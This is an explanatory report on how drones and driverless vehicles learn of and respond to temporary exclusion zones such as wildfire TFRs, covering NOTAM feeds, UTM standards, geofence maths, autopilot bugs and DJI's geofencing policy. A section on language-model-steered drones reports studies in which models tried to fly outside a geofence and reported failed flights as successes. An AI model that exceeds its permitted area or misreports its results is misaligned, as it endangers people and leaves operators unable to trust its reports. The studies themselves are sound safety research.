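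The FAA issues more than four million NOTAMs a year, most of them about matters such as closed runways and unlit towers. FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs* explains that users can filter and sort the notices but must decide for themselves which ones matter. The new service doesn't change the FAA's rules for what a NOTAM contains. The agency also plans to adopt the international NOTAM format at a date it has yet to set, so companies that write software for today's American format will have to revise it. In August 2025, the FAA (2025) revised its instructions for writing NOTAMs to include restrictions that apply only to unmanned aircraft, so software now has to identify which aircraft a zone covers as well as its location.

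The April changeover caused some TFRs to go missing from the FAA's public TFR site, according to the FAA's *Missing TFRs from Website*, though the agency's separate NOTAM search still listed them.

The way fire agencies order TFRs is changing too. When NWCG published its standards in March 2026, the FAA was partway through a two- to three-year overhaul of the ordering software, and NWCG warned dispatchers that the information they submit might change significantly. A faster feed won't help much if dispatchers still have to convert coordinates and telephone the control center.

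### Passing zones between drone operators

In the arrangement described so far, each company fetches zones from the FAA by itself. Unmanned traffic management (UTM) also connects the companies to each other. It is meant to let many operators fly in the same low airspace without a controller talking to each of them, by having their software share flight plans and, in some designs, zones.

The main technical standard is F3548, which the standards body ASTM International published in 2021. It covers the exchange of data between UAS service suppliers, the companies that provide UTM services to drone operators. F3548 calls a zone a constraint: one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time, to which a restriction or some other piece of information applies. The standard separates two functions. Constraint management is the job of publishing a zone on behalf of an authority, and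 constraint processing is the job of receiving zones and applying them to customers' flights. The exchange works roughly as follows:

1. An authorized body gives the details of the zone to a supplier that performs constraint management.
2. That supplier registers the zone in a shared directory, called the Discovery and Synchronization Service. The directory holds the place, the time and the name of the supplier, and leaves the full details with the supplier.
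3. The directory returns a list of the other suppliers that have subscribed to news about that airspace.
4. The first supplier sends the details straight to them.
5. Each recipient that performs constraint processing compares the zone with its customers' flights and informs those affected.

The suppliers therefore don't have to keep checking for changes. In the earlier example, the one-minute wait for the next refresh would fall to the time the messages take to arrive, provided the drone's operator passes the change on just as quickly.

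F3548 standardizes how suppliers exchange data, but it doesn't oblige fire agencies to send them closures or determine which bodies may publish a zone. A fast network doesn't remove the delay when a closure starts as a form in a dispatch office. A supplier may also support flight plan sharing but not constraints, so an operator buying "UTM" has to ask which functions are included.

Information could also flow back to the fire crew. The U.S. Forest Service told Congress in 2021 that it was working with NASA and the FAA on a project called Scalable Traffic Management for Emergency Response Operations. UTM would let aircraft responding to a fire locate drones, which tanker pilots can't do with their current instruments. This would work only for drones connected to the network, so a sightseer's drone with no UTM service would be as hard to find as before.

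### Europe's U-space

The European Union's regulation on drone operations requires member states that define geographical zones for drones to publish them, with their periods of validity, in a common digital format. A manufacturer can therefore write software for one format instead of 27, although each country still decides which areas to close.

Another regulation, 2021/664, has applied since January 2023 to airspace that a country designates as U-space, the EU's name for an area with UTM services. Drone operators there must use certified service providers. One of the compulsory services is geo-awareness, in which the provider tells the operator about the conditions for flying in that airspace, the geographical zones and any temporary restrictions. The provider must send this information in time for the operator to deal with an emergency, and include the time of the update with a version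 number, a period of validity or both.

That last requirement, the time of the update, lets the operator's software distinguish a feed with no new restrictions from a broken one. If a service normally refreshes every minute but its latest update is two hours old, something has gone wrong, and the operator can keep its drones on the ground.

Dynamic airspace reconfiguration is used when crewed aircraft need to cross U-space inside controlled airspace, such as when a medical helicopter has to land at a hospital in the middle of a delivery area. The air traffic controller temporarily reduces the space open to drones by moving its sides or ceiling, and notifies the U-space service providers, which inform their customers. The controller can decide on and issue the change without a dispatch form or a second office's approval. This process should be much shorter than the one for an American wildfire,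 but its purpose is narrower, since it only keeps drones apart from aircraft that a controller is already handling.

U-space covers only airspace that a country has already designated, and a forest fire may well start outside it. Outside U-space, the operator depends on the published national zones and on how often its own software fetches them.

### The proposed US rules for long-distance drones

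On August 7, 2025, the FAA published two proposed regulations for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, Part 108 for operators and Part 146 for data providers. Companies now need waivers or exemptions for most such flights. Under Part 108, they could instead get a permit or a certificate to fly routinely at up to 400 feet, using automated aircraft that staff supervise but do not steer by hand.

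Operators would rely on strategic deconfliction, which compares their planned flights with other operators' plans to keep the drones apart, and on conformance monitoring, which checks whether drones keep to their plans. Part 146 would create a certificate for companies that supply such services, called automated data service providers. An operator could also get the certificate and supply its own services. A provider would have to show the FAA that its service meets accepted technical standards and that it protects its systems against attack.

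Part 146 would change the legal position of the companies between the FAA and drone operators. LAANC suppliers work under an agreement with the FAA, while a Part 146 provider would hold a certificate that the FAA could suspend. The effect on exclusion zones depends a good deal on which standards the FAA accepts. If they include the constraint functions of F3548, a certified provider's customers could receive a message about a new TFR within seconds of its publication. If they cover only flight plans, each operator will still need its own way to get the NOTAM data.

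The rule could also affect the hours before a fire has a TFR. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to Part 108 drones, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). There would be exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and for those in the busier kinds of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A small aircraft scouting a new fire in open country might not qualify for any of these, so fire crews would have more reason to request a TFR early and make sure their aircraft broadcast. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

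The FAA had not published the final rule as of December 3, 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing it since July 10. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the date of the proposal to issue the final rule, so the deadline is December 7. The agency published the proposal almost a year late.

### Road closures as data

Driverless cars have no equivalent of the NOTAM, so companies have to combine announcements from many road agencies. The Work Zone Data Exchange, a specification that the US Department of Transportation developed with road agencies and companies, makes this easier by giving the announcements a common format. Agencies adopt it voluntarily and publish downloadable feeds.

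A feed is a file in GeoJSON, a widely used text format for map data. Unlike a TFR, which closes a volume of air, each record in the feed describes a stretch of road. It gives a line along the road, the direction of travel, the start and end times and the effect on traffic, down to individual lanes if the agency knows it. The publisher can also mark whether somebody has verified the positions and times, and state how often it updates the feed. NOTAMs include neither. A car company can therefore distinguish a closure planned for 9 p.m. from one where the crew has put out its cones and can, for instance, avoid verified closures but only slow down to look for unverified ones.

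The delay is calculated the same way for a car as for the drone, but late data usually matter less on the road because the car may still detect the cones. The data are most useful for route planning, since a car that learns of a closure several blocks away can take another street.

The exchange covers roadworks and the detours around them, so it would not normally include a police cordon around a burning house, and the officers at the scene have no form for adding one. In California, emergency officials can instead send an emergency geofencing message for such a closure.

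## What should a machine do when a zone appears around it?

When a zone record arrives, the software must first check whether the machine is inside the zone. If the machine is outside, the software must stop or turn it before the edge. If it is already inside, the operator should have decided beforehand what the machine does next, because a drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 900 meters if a supervisor takes a minute to decide.

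### The geofence check

The check covers place, height and time, and the machine is inside the zone only if it meets all three conditions.

For a circular zone, the software calculates the distance from the machine to the center and compares it with the radius. For a polygon, it usually draws an imaginary line from the machine to a point far outside the zone and counts how many sides the line crosses. Each crossing takes the line into or out of the zone, and the line ends outside, so an odd count means the machine is inside and an even count, including zero, means it is outside. The method also works for polygons with indentations, which is useful because fires spread unevenly. Some geofences are rectangles between two latitudes and two longitudes, a form listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), and these need only four comparisons.

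The software checks height by comparing the machine's altitude with the zone's floor and ceiling, which must all be measured from the same reference point. The Palisades notice gave its ceiling in feet above sea level, while many drones measure height from where they took off. A drone 300 feet above a launch site at 1,000 feet is 1,300 feet above sea level. Confusing the two heights is harmless under a ceiling of 7,000 feet, but it could put a drone inside a zone whose floor is above the ground.

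The time test compares the current time with the start and end of the closure. If a drone will reach the area in 20 minutes, it also needs to run the test for its arrival time. The method in *Multi UAVs Preflight Planning in a Shared and Dynamic Airspace* (2026) calculates, for each point on the map, the periods when a drone could be there without entering an active zone. It then searches for a route that reaches each point along the way during one of those periods, and delays takeoff if necessary. The search takes place before departure, so a zone published during the flight would require a new search.

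The software has to test each remaining leg of the route against the zone's boundary. Checking only the waypoints, the points the route passes through, can miss a straight leg that crosses the zone between two permitted waypoints. The software has to repeat the test whenever the zone or the route changes.

### How far from the edge to react

A drone that reacts only at the boundary will cross it, so software has to treat the zone as larger than it is. A simple estimate of the extra distance is:

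margin = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

The first term is the distance the drone covers before it starts to slow down. The second is its braking distance, and the third allows for errors in satellite positioning. For a drone that flies at 15 meters per second (about 34 miles an hour), reacts in 2 seconds, brakes at 5 meters per second squared and has a position error of 5 meters, the terms are 30, 22.5 and 5 meters, so the margin is 57.5 meters.

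Doubling the speed to 30 meters per second raises the margin to 155 meters, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The margin also depends on reaction time. The slower drone needs only 30.5 meters if its onboard software reacts in 0.2 seconds, but 177.5 meters if it has to wait 10 seconds for a supervisor who is watching several aircraft.

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its turning radius replaces the stopping distance. At 25 meters per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 110 meters in still air. With the same reaction time and position error as before, the margin is about 165 meters, and a wind blowing toward the zone would increase it.

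ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, has a setting for this distance. ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* warns that imperfect height control can still cause a breach if the margin is too tight. Bad fence data, satellite positioning failures, severe weather and faulty motors or control surfaces can also cause incursions, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). Apart from ordinary position error, the formula covers none of these causes, nor does it cover the rounding of a TFR's coordinates, which can shift a corner by roughly eight times the 57.5 meters in the example.

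### When the zone is declared around the drone

The margin doesn't help if the FAA closes the airspace while the drone is inside it. PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, rejects any new geofence that a flying drone would immediately breach, according to the *Geofence* page of its manual. This prevents a mistaken upload from triggering a sudden landing or a motor shutdown, but PX4 would also reject a TFR drawn over a drone in flight. The operator's software would have to direct the drone out of the zone before uploading the fence.

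The zone over the Eaton Fire had a radius of five nautical miles, or about 9.3 kilometers. A drone at the center flying at 15 meters per second needs a little over ten minutes to leave. A tailwind of 5 meters per second cuts that to under eight minutes, and a headwind of the same speed raises it to more than fifteen. The edge is equally far from the center in every direction, so the drone should fly downwind unless aircraft are working on that side.

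Landing takes much less time. From 120 meters, about the usual US limit for small drones, a descent at 3 meters per second lasts 40 seconds. In that time the drone could fly 600 meters, so leaving is quicker only if the edge is closer than that. In a zone of this size, the strip within 600 meters of the edge makes up about an eighth of the area, so landing clears the airspace sooner in most of the zone.

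| Response | Time in the air inside the zone, starting from the center | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the shortest path | About 10 minutes | The edge is close, or there is nowhere safe to land |
| Land at once | About 40 seconds | The drone is deep inside the zone and the ground below is clear |
| Return home | About 4 minutes if home is 3 kilometers away, including the descent | Home is close, or is outside the zone and the route there is short |
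| Hold position | Until someone intervenes or the battery runs low | The drone is still outside the zone |
| Finish the task | As long as the task takes | The official in charge has approved the flight |

A drone that lands on a road full of evacuating cars, or among firefighters, may do more harm than one that spends another two minutes in the air. Its lithium battery can also start a fire after a bad landing in dry brush. Flying out close to the ground is dangerous too, because firefighting aircraft also work there. For a drone deep inside a fire zone, the best general rule is probably to land at the nearest place already known to be clear, and to head for the edge if there is none within reach. The operator needs a map of such places before the flight.

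Software can make this choice quickly. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner for emergency landings that weighs the population under the route against time spent in busy airspace or near prohibited zones. In a computer study of the area around Washington, D.C., the planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered only the airspace. A drone at 15 meters per second flies about 44 meters in that time, which is negligible in a zone 9.3 kilometers in radius. A small drone's processor would be slower.

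Holding position makes sense when a zone is ahead of a drone, but it is a poor response when the drone is already inside, even though some drones do it by default. DeltaQuad's *Geofence failsafe trigger*, part of the drone maker's manual, describes aircraft that circle at the point where they breach a geofence. Inside a fire zone, such a drone would stay in the way of firefighting aircraft until somebody intervened. Finishing the task would also keep the drone in the zone, and a delivery deadline doesn't justify that. A drone that is already lowering its parcel to the ground may still be better off landing there than climbing away.

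An operator who can't tell where the boundary is can't calculate the shortest path out. This can happen under the US ban on drones near moving federal vehicles. According to *Moving Drone No-Fly Zones*, an article by the pilot training company Drone U, the FAA advised pilots to land if they had reason to believe that a protected operation was nearby.

A driverless car can stop where it is, but it may then block the road, as some robotaxis have done. Leaving by the nearest open street is often better.

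### If home is inside the zone or the link is lost

For a hobby drone, returning home automatically is usually a good response, even if home is inside the new zone. The pilot should be able to see the drone, so home is at most a minute or two away, and the pilot is there to watch it land. Most of the drones that have broken wildfire restrictions were hobby drones.

A delivery or survey drone may be 20 kilometers from home, and an automatic return can take it into the zone if the straight route back crosses the zone or home is inside it. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that the PX4 autopilot doesn't consistently check a changed home position against active no-fly zones. An operator who moved the home point during a flight could therefore send the drone into a zone when it returned.

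INAV, another open-source autopilot, calculates a path home that avoids the no-fly zones stored in the drone. If no such path exists, it either flies straight home through the zones or makes an emergency landing, depending on a setting. For a fire zone, the operator should choose the emergency landing. ArduPilot can return the drone to the nearest of several prepared landing points instead of home. But once its fixed-wing version has started a recovery that changes the flight mode, it records further breaches but does not respond to them, so a return that crosses a second zone will continue.

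A drone that loses its data link can't receive zones that the FAA publishes afterwards. It follows a setting that the operator chose before takeoff, which in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* can be to do nothing, hold, return, land, disarm or terminate the flight. None of these is right for every flight. Returning home is reasonable while home is outside every known zone, but if a new zone then covers home, the operator can't change the setting over a broken link. It therefore helps to store several landing points and, while the link still works, remove any that a new zone covers.

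If a drone without a link is heading for a new zone, its operator can still call the number in the NOTAM and warn the people running the operation there. The operator should be able to give them the drone's last position and height, its stored route and when its battery will run out. That would let the fire crew keep aircraft away from that route rather than suspend all flying.

### Runtime assurance

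Route-planning software is too complex to test in every situation. Runtime assurance lets engineers use it without trusting it completely. A much simpler program, the monitor, compares the aircraft's position and speed with a few fixed limits. While the aircraft is safe, the planner's commands pass through unchanged. If a command would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and hands control to a simple recovery function, which might brake, turn or land. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the recovery function work. The monitor for a geofence needs little more than the check and the margin described above.

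NASA's Safeguard, an early example for small drones, is a separate device with its own electronics. It has a warning layer and a termination layer around each no-fly zone, and it can signal a cut in power to the motors if the drone reaches the termination layer. NASA (2020) flew multirotor drones with Safeguard and deliberately terminated two of them in flight to collect data on how they fell. The distance a drone travels while falling affects how wide the termination layer needs to be. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at 120 meters while flying at 15 meters per second lands about 5 seconds later and 74 meters away. Air resistance shortens that distance, but a tailwind lengthens it.

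Termination suits a drone that is about to leave its permitted area, because a crash inside that area is better than an escape. It is a bad response to a zone declared around a drone, because the drone would drop wherever it was. A monitor that accepts new zones in flight therefore needs one response for a drone approaching a zone and another for a drone already inside it.

NASA's ICAROUS, described in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), is closer to what the second case needs. The software avoids fixed obstacles, keeps a safe distance from other aircraft and calculates maneuvers to recover from a conflict. The project aimed to add monitors that alert the operator when the aircraft violates a requirement, leaving the operator to return it to a safe state. NASA later tested a more automatic version on small drones (Ancel et al., 2024). A system independent of the autopilot assessed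 the risk in real time, and either the system or the pilot carried out the response.

In the most demanding flight test, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a safety filter on an F-16 test aircraft gradually took over more of the control as the pilot flew toward a geofence, then turned the jet parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll the aircraft into the fence, and the filter prevented it. The test shows that a filter can keep a fast jet from crossing a boundary even when the pilot keeps steering toward it. But the engineers had set the boundary in advance, so the test does not show whether a filter can get an aircraft out of a zone that appears around it.

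### Tests with zones that change in flight

The most relevant evidence on new zones, from Liang and colleagues, is not reassuring. They had language models read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, identify possible logic errors and write tests to run in a simulator. The models suggested 428 possible errors, of which 193 were suitable for the simulator. After a language model analyzed the flight logs and two experts reviewed the findings, 105 separate errors remained. Eight were failures of safeguards such as geofences.

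An operator may upload a permitted route and later upload a no-fly zone that covers part of it. PX4 accepts the zone but doesn't reliably recheck the route, so the drone can follow it into the closed area. A TFR published during a flight would create the same situation. PX4 can push the drone back out, but only after it has entered the zone.

PX4 checks a route against the current fences before running it, so uploading the route again after the zone appears should force a new check. The obvious first step is to pause the drone, but Liang and colleagues found another error in which a pause command could change the displayed mode to "hold" while the drone continued toward its next waypoint. Operators should watch the drone's speed and position rather than its displayed mode.

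A third error occurs in narrow gaps between zones. When a drone drifts into a zone, PX4 pushes it back the way it came. In a narrow gap, this can carry the drone into the zone behind it. PX4 then pushes it forward again, and the drone can go back and forth until the operator takes over. The FAA could create such gaps by closing two nearby areas during wildfires. A better recovery function would account for all the zones before choosing a direction.

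All these results come from simulation, but the simulator runs the actual autopilot code, so logic errors like these are likely to occur on a real drone too, unless the developers have since fixed them.

Replanning works better in research software built for it. Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson (2026), in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees*, simulated a 35-kilogram fixed-wing drone carrying medical supplies between two hospitals in British Columbia. Their planner tries many sequences of waypoints and concentrates on those that avoid terrain and no-fly zones and leave the most energy at arrival. It represents ordinary zones as cylinders of unlimited height.

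In the main test of replanning, the drone was warned of an approaching storm front 300 seconds into the flight, and the planner treated the storm as a moving no-fly zone. The planner discarded its old plans and started again from the drone's current position. It found a safe diversion within 82 seconds of the warning, while the drone flew about two kilometers. The first diversion used more energy than necessary, and the planner improved it over the next few cycles.

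The storm front moved at 90 kilometers an hour, the same as the drone's airspeed, so the drone couldn't have outrun it in still air. It escaped because the warning came while the storm was still some way off. A drone gets no such warning when a zone is declared directly overhead, and an 82-second search would be too slow if landing takes 40 seconds. An operator would want the drone to follow a simple rule first and the planner to refine the route afterwards. The planner ran on an eight-core computer on the ground, and flight trials are still to come.

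### Drones steered by language models

Some researchers now let a language model direct a drone by calling functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The autopilot still keeps the aircraft stable, while the model chooses what to do next. This raises the question of whether the model will keep the drone out of a zone.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) placed a server between the model and the drone to check each command against a geofence the model can't alter. In 110 simulated trials, they told eleven models to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometers away, outside the fence. In 48 trials the model sent no command to go there, and in the other 62 the server refused the command, so no drone left the permitted area. When they ran the same mission through another server that had no geofence, the drone left the area in 9 of 30 trials.

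The separate check was therefore enough, unlike good behavior by the model. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves, and their fence has no height limits, though the server has a separate altitude limit. They also flew real quadcopters, but only inside netted cages. In one flight, a script ordered a drone to a point 30 meters outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

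If a zone appears around a drone, the server needs a recovery function that moves the drone out. A server that only refuses commands would leave the drone hovering inside the zone, and it might even refuse the first leg of the way out because that leg ends inside the zone. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their system mostly lacks a recovery function, and they did not test a change of plan in flight.

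Speed is another reason to keep the model out of the emergency response. The models took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds for each step, with no upper limit, while the server's check added about 0.12 milliseconds. At 15 meters per second, a drone travels more than 46 meters during a 3.1-second step, and leaving a zone may take several steps. The operator should also use position data, rather than the model's account, to confirm that the drone has left the zone, because the models reported 62 of the 124 failed flights in the whole study as successes.

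*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses the model less often. The model writes a complete flight plan in one step, and ordinary software carries it out. A separate check corrects any height outside the permitted range and cancels any movement that would cross a geofence around the takeoff point. The paper tests 108 written instructions in simulation, eight of which ask for something unsafe. The results are preliminary and don't include an overall success rate. The design has a weakness for temporary zones, because the system requests a new plan only when a step fails and so misses any change in the surroundings that doesn't cause a failure.

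Designers should decide before the flight which requirement a drone will relax if its task conflicts with a zone. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a language model translates the instruction into formal logic, and a solver looks for a route that satisfies it. In one example, the drone has to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle makes this impossible. The software identifies the conflicting requirements and extends the deadline but keeps the order to avoid the obstacle, so the drone takes a detour and arrives late. Extending the deadline would also suit a delivery drone that meets a new TFR, provided that its battery can cover the detour.

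Tests of models' knowledge of airspace rules provide less complete evidence. On *UAVBench* (2025), a set of questions about drone flight scenarios, the best model scored 82.7 percent on governance, ethics and security. Models did much better on security questions than on mission policy and compliance. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well score higher. But in the trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, the drones stayed inside because software blocked commands that would have taken them out, and better scores on a written test wouldn't remove the need for that software.

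### What rules and standards require

US rules forbid flight in a TFR but give no procedure for a drone that is already there when one takes effect. The FAA's *Hurricane Toolkit* confirms that people may not take off, fly or land in an active TFR without specific authorization. Read literally, this leaves a drone caught by a new zone with no lawful option, since it may neither fly out nor land. The FAA seems unlikely to punish a pilot for landing promptly, but a company programming a fleet needs a written answer. The remote pilot is responsible for complying, so for now the pilot also has to choose between landing and flying out.

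The FAA's concept for unmanned traffic management, *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), includes a short-notice closure for drones called a UAS Volume Restriction. The document is not a regulation, so it places no duty on operators. The pending Part 108 rule would be a good place to specify what a drone should do when a closure appears around it.

ASTM's F3269 standard sets out how to use runtime assurance to bound the behavior of complex software in aircraft. Under the standard, engineers should develop the monitor to a level of reliability that depends on a formal safety assessment. The standard covers the structure of the system, and the designer still has to decide whether recovery means leaving the zone, landing or something else.

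Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has gone further on language models, but only in non-binding draft guidance. As Ramos Silva and Burke describe it, the draft would allow a large general-purpose model only in functions whose failure could reduce safety at most slightly. Moving a drone out of a firefighting plane's way would not qualify, so under this guidance the operator would have to give that job to the monitor and its recovery function.

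## Should a drone refuse to enter a zone, or only warn its pilot?

A consumer drone's manufacturer usually decides whether the geofence blocks the drone or only warns the pilot, because it supplies the software. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, blocked its drones from sensitive places for about a decade, then began replacing the blocks with warnings in 2024. This evidence comes almost entirely from drones that people flew by hand.

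### How DJI's blocking geofences worked

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, when anyone could buy a drone in a shop and there were few rules for flying one. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds. DJI then announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and restrict flights around more than 10,000 airports, Kedmey (2015) reported. The company called the update mandatory, although most owners could decline it and miss only later features.

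A fixed list of airports doesn't cover wildfires. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reported that in November 2015 DJI announced a new version of its geofencing system, which added live data on temporary flight restrictions (TFRs). By default, drones would not take off in or enter a closed area, but pilots with a legitimate reason could authorize themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card. By July 2016 the system, called GEO, was due to update automatically with wildfire TFRs (DroneLife, 2016).

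DJI's GEO system had four types of zone: Warning, Enhanced Warning, Authorization and Restricted. A drone could not enter a Restricted Zone, such as one at an airport, unless DJI's staff approved an application. An Authorization Zone also blocked flight by default, but a pilot with a verified account could unlock it without waiting for DJI. The company usually put temporary flight restrictions (TFRs) in Authorization Zones, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2017 collision. A pilot could therefore usually unlock a wildfire closure.

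Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*, from a newsroom affiliated with an investment firm, quotes DJI on how the block worked. A drone that reached the boundary in flight would slow down and hover. If it got inside anyway, it would land automatically, and the pilot could move it sideways but not make it climb.

The 2017 collision shows how the system could fail without the pilot noticing. On September 21, a DJI Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, in airspace that the FAA had closed to drones for the United Nations General Assembly. The hobbyist had flown it 2.5 miles away, out of sight. He told investigators that he didn't know about temporary flight restrictions and relied on the app, which had given no warning.

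The app could not have warned the pilot. In August, DJI had found a fault that kept some authorized users from unlocking certain temporary flight restrictions (TFRs). After many complaints, it switched off the whole TFR function without telling users and restored it only in October. Even a working function might not have helped, because the pilot's tablet had no cellular connection at the launch site to download new zones. The NTSB blamed the pilot for flying beyond his line of sight, but also concluded that relying solely on the advisory functions of an uncertified app is not enough.

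### From blocks to warnings

DJI began the change in Europe, announcing on January 4, 2024 that it would start replacing its own zones with official national data in ten countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU was due to follow in January 2025.

EU rules had just begun to require manufacturers to let users download and display official zone data. HeliOps describes this as an order to eliminate geofences, but DJI's notice mentions only the duty to provide the data. By DJI's account, then, the rules did not force it to stop blocking flights.

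On January 13, 2025, DJI changed its Restricted Zones in the US to Enhanced Warning Zones and began displaying FAA data in its app (DJI, 2025). The change also removed the block on flying into wildfire temporary flight restrictions (TFRs), according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*. Pilots had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update" to get the new data, so drones probably didn't all change on the same day.

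On November 17, 2025, DJI began extending the change to its remaining international markets. It planned to close its unlock request service by early 2026, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). It is unclear whether "international" includes mainland China, DJI's home market.

### DJI's reasons

DJI's main argument is that the operator is responsible for where a drone flies. Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, told The Verge's Hollister in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a Cessna pilot has trained with an instructor, while Welsh described customers who could buy a drone and be flying within 30 minutes.

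The company also argued that regulators now have better tools. The FAA requires many drones to use Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position, and usually the position of its control station. Police can use that signal to find a pilot, but only once the drone is in the air, whereas a block can stop the drone from taking off.

A more practical complaint was that DJI's zones often didn't match the official ones. The company had based its airport zones on an International Civil Aviation Organization standard, which DJI says did not always match FAA data. A pilot could get nearly instant FAA permission through LAANC and then have to wait for someone at DJI to review an unlock application. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a company inspecting roofs could easily need both approvals and miss its time slot.

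In October 2023, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) warned of similar discrepancies between official restrictions and those in manufacturers' systems, and advised pilots not to rely solely on the manufacturers' systems. The regulator also wrote to ask one large manufacturer, which it didn't name, to correct its data.

Police and fire crews had the strongest complaint. Wayne Baker, who works with public safety agencies for DJI, said that some crews ran into restrictions daily or weekly. A crew helping a neighboring agency could spend minutes or hours getting a drone unlocked. Colorado's fire technology center published a template letter for agencies requesting an unlock, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*. Baker and Welsh knew of no case in which a delay had caused a death, though Baker thought it reasonable to infer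 that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

DJI's reasons for dropping its default blocks apply better to airports than to wildfires. The mismatch with FAA data came from DJI's airport zones, and the long waits came from applications that its staff had to review. DJI's wildfire zones followed the FAA's temporary flight restrictions, and pilots could unlock them on their own. The company could have adopted FAA data at airports and kept the default block over fires. Welsh said DJI had considered keeping blocks at certain sensitive sites but decided that this would still take responsibility away from the operator.

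Welsh's one argument specific to fires was that a hard lock might stop firefighters while letting sightseers through, because a new TFR reaches only drones whose pilots go online. That is a good reason not to use a hard lock, but DJI's fire zones didn't use one.

DJI also wrote that GEO had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". This is hard to reconcile with its 2015 promise that, by default, drones would not take off in or fly into dangerous places.

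### The critics and the FAA

Brendan Schulman, who led the development of GEO as DJI's policy chief and later left the company, wrote that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes the passage, which includes no figures. Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, told NBC 7 that a warning is the least effective option and called the change "inexcusable".

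The most useful criticism comes from a former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News. Dozens of times, the team detected pilots switching DJI drones off and on inside protected airspace as they tried to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find and educate the pilots before they could launch. The writer expected incursions to rise without the block, but agreed with DJI that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace. This account relies on memory rather than a count of incidents, but it describes how a block could prevent an incursion.

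Critics also doubted that Remote ID could replace the block. Drones under 250 grams don't always have to broadcast it, and the drone that hit the firefighting plane over the Palisades weighed less than that. DJI told The Verge that it didn't know whether that drone had been broadcasting. DJI gave the FBI the purchaser's email address and shipping information. Investigators of the 2017 Black Hawk collision also used DJI's sales records after finding a serial number on a motor stuck in the helicopter.

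DJI had added its blocks voluntarily, and no FAA rule kept it from removing them. The FAA declined to comment to NBC 7 on the change but stated that it "does not require geo-fencing from drone manufacturers". Engadget wrote that the agency requires operators to be warned about restricted areas, but the FAA's statement contains no such requirement. After drones flew close to airliners at Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced legislation to mandate geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled.

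### Was the Palisades drone's geofence working?

DJI's removal of the block cannot have caused the Palisades collision, because the drone hit the plane on January 9, four days before the change. DJI announced the change within days of the collision, but says it had planned the update months earlier and delayed it to make sure it worked properly.

The collision therefore happened while DJI was still blocking flights. Welsh said the company had placed a self-unlocking zone over the fires, and that a drone would receive it only if its pilot connected to the internet. Public records don't show whether this drone had downloaded the zone.

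Several explanations are possible. Three days after the collision, DroneXL (2025) suggested that a drone without a connection might not have had the new TFR. The defense said the geofence failed, but this was part of a plea for leniency, according to NBC Los Angeles, not a technical finding. The pilot could also have unlocked the zone himself. The FBI handled the investigation, so no NTSB report will settle the question.

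Sources disagree on whether the collision happened inside the zone. Avitt, writing for the Forest Service, states that the drone was violating the TFR. HeliOps reports that nobody could determine whether the impact was inside or outside the zone. HeliOps also puts the collision at about 10 a.m., several hours earlier than other accounts, so its details may be less reliable.

HeliOps also reports that DJI's zones ran hours behind the FAA's changes and that pilots had to restart the system to get new ones. A delay of a few hours probably doesn't explain this case. The FAA had not moved the zone's corners since the previous afternoon, so the old version would still have covered the right area, unless DJI's system deleted it before loading the replacement. A simpler explanation is that the drone had not been online since the fire started, but this is a guess.

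### Did blocking reduce incursions?

No published study isolates the effect of DJI's blocks. The available incursion counts are a poor substitute because they include only drones that somebody saw or detected, so they omit flights that the blocks prevented.

The interagency count fell between 2016 and 2019, after DJI had begun loading wildfire TFRs. The fall is consistent with an effect, but outreach and the location of the fires could also explain it. DJI's outage from August to October 2017 covered part of the fire season and could have served as a natural experiment, but the published figure for that year is not broken down by month.

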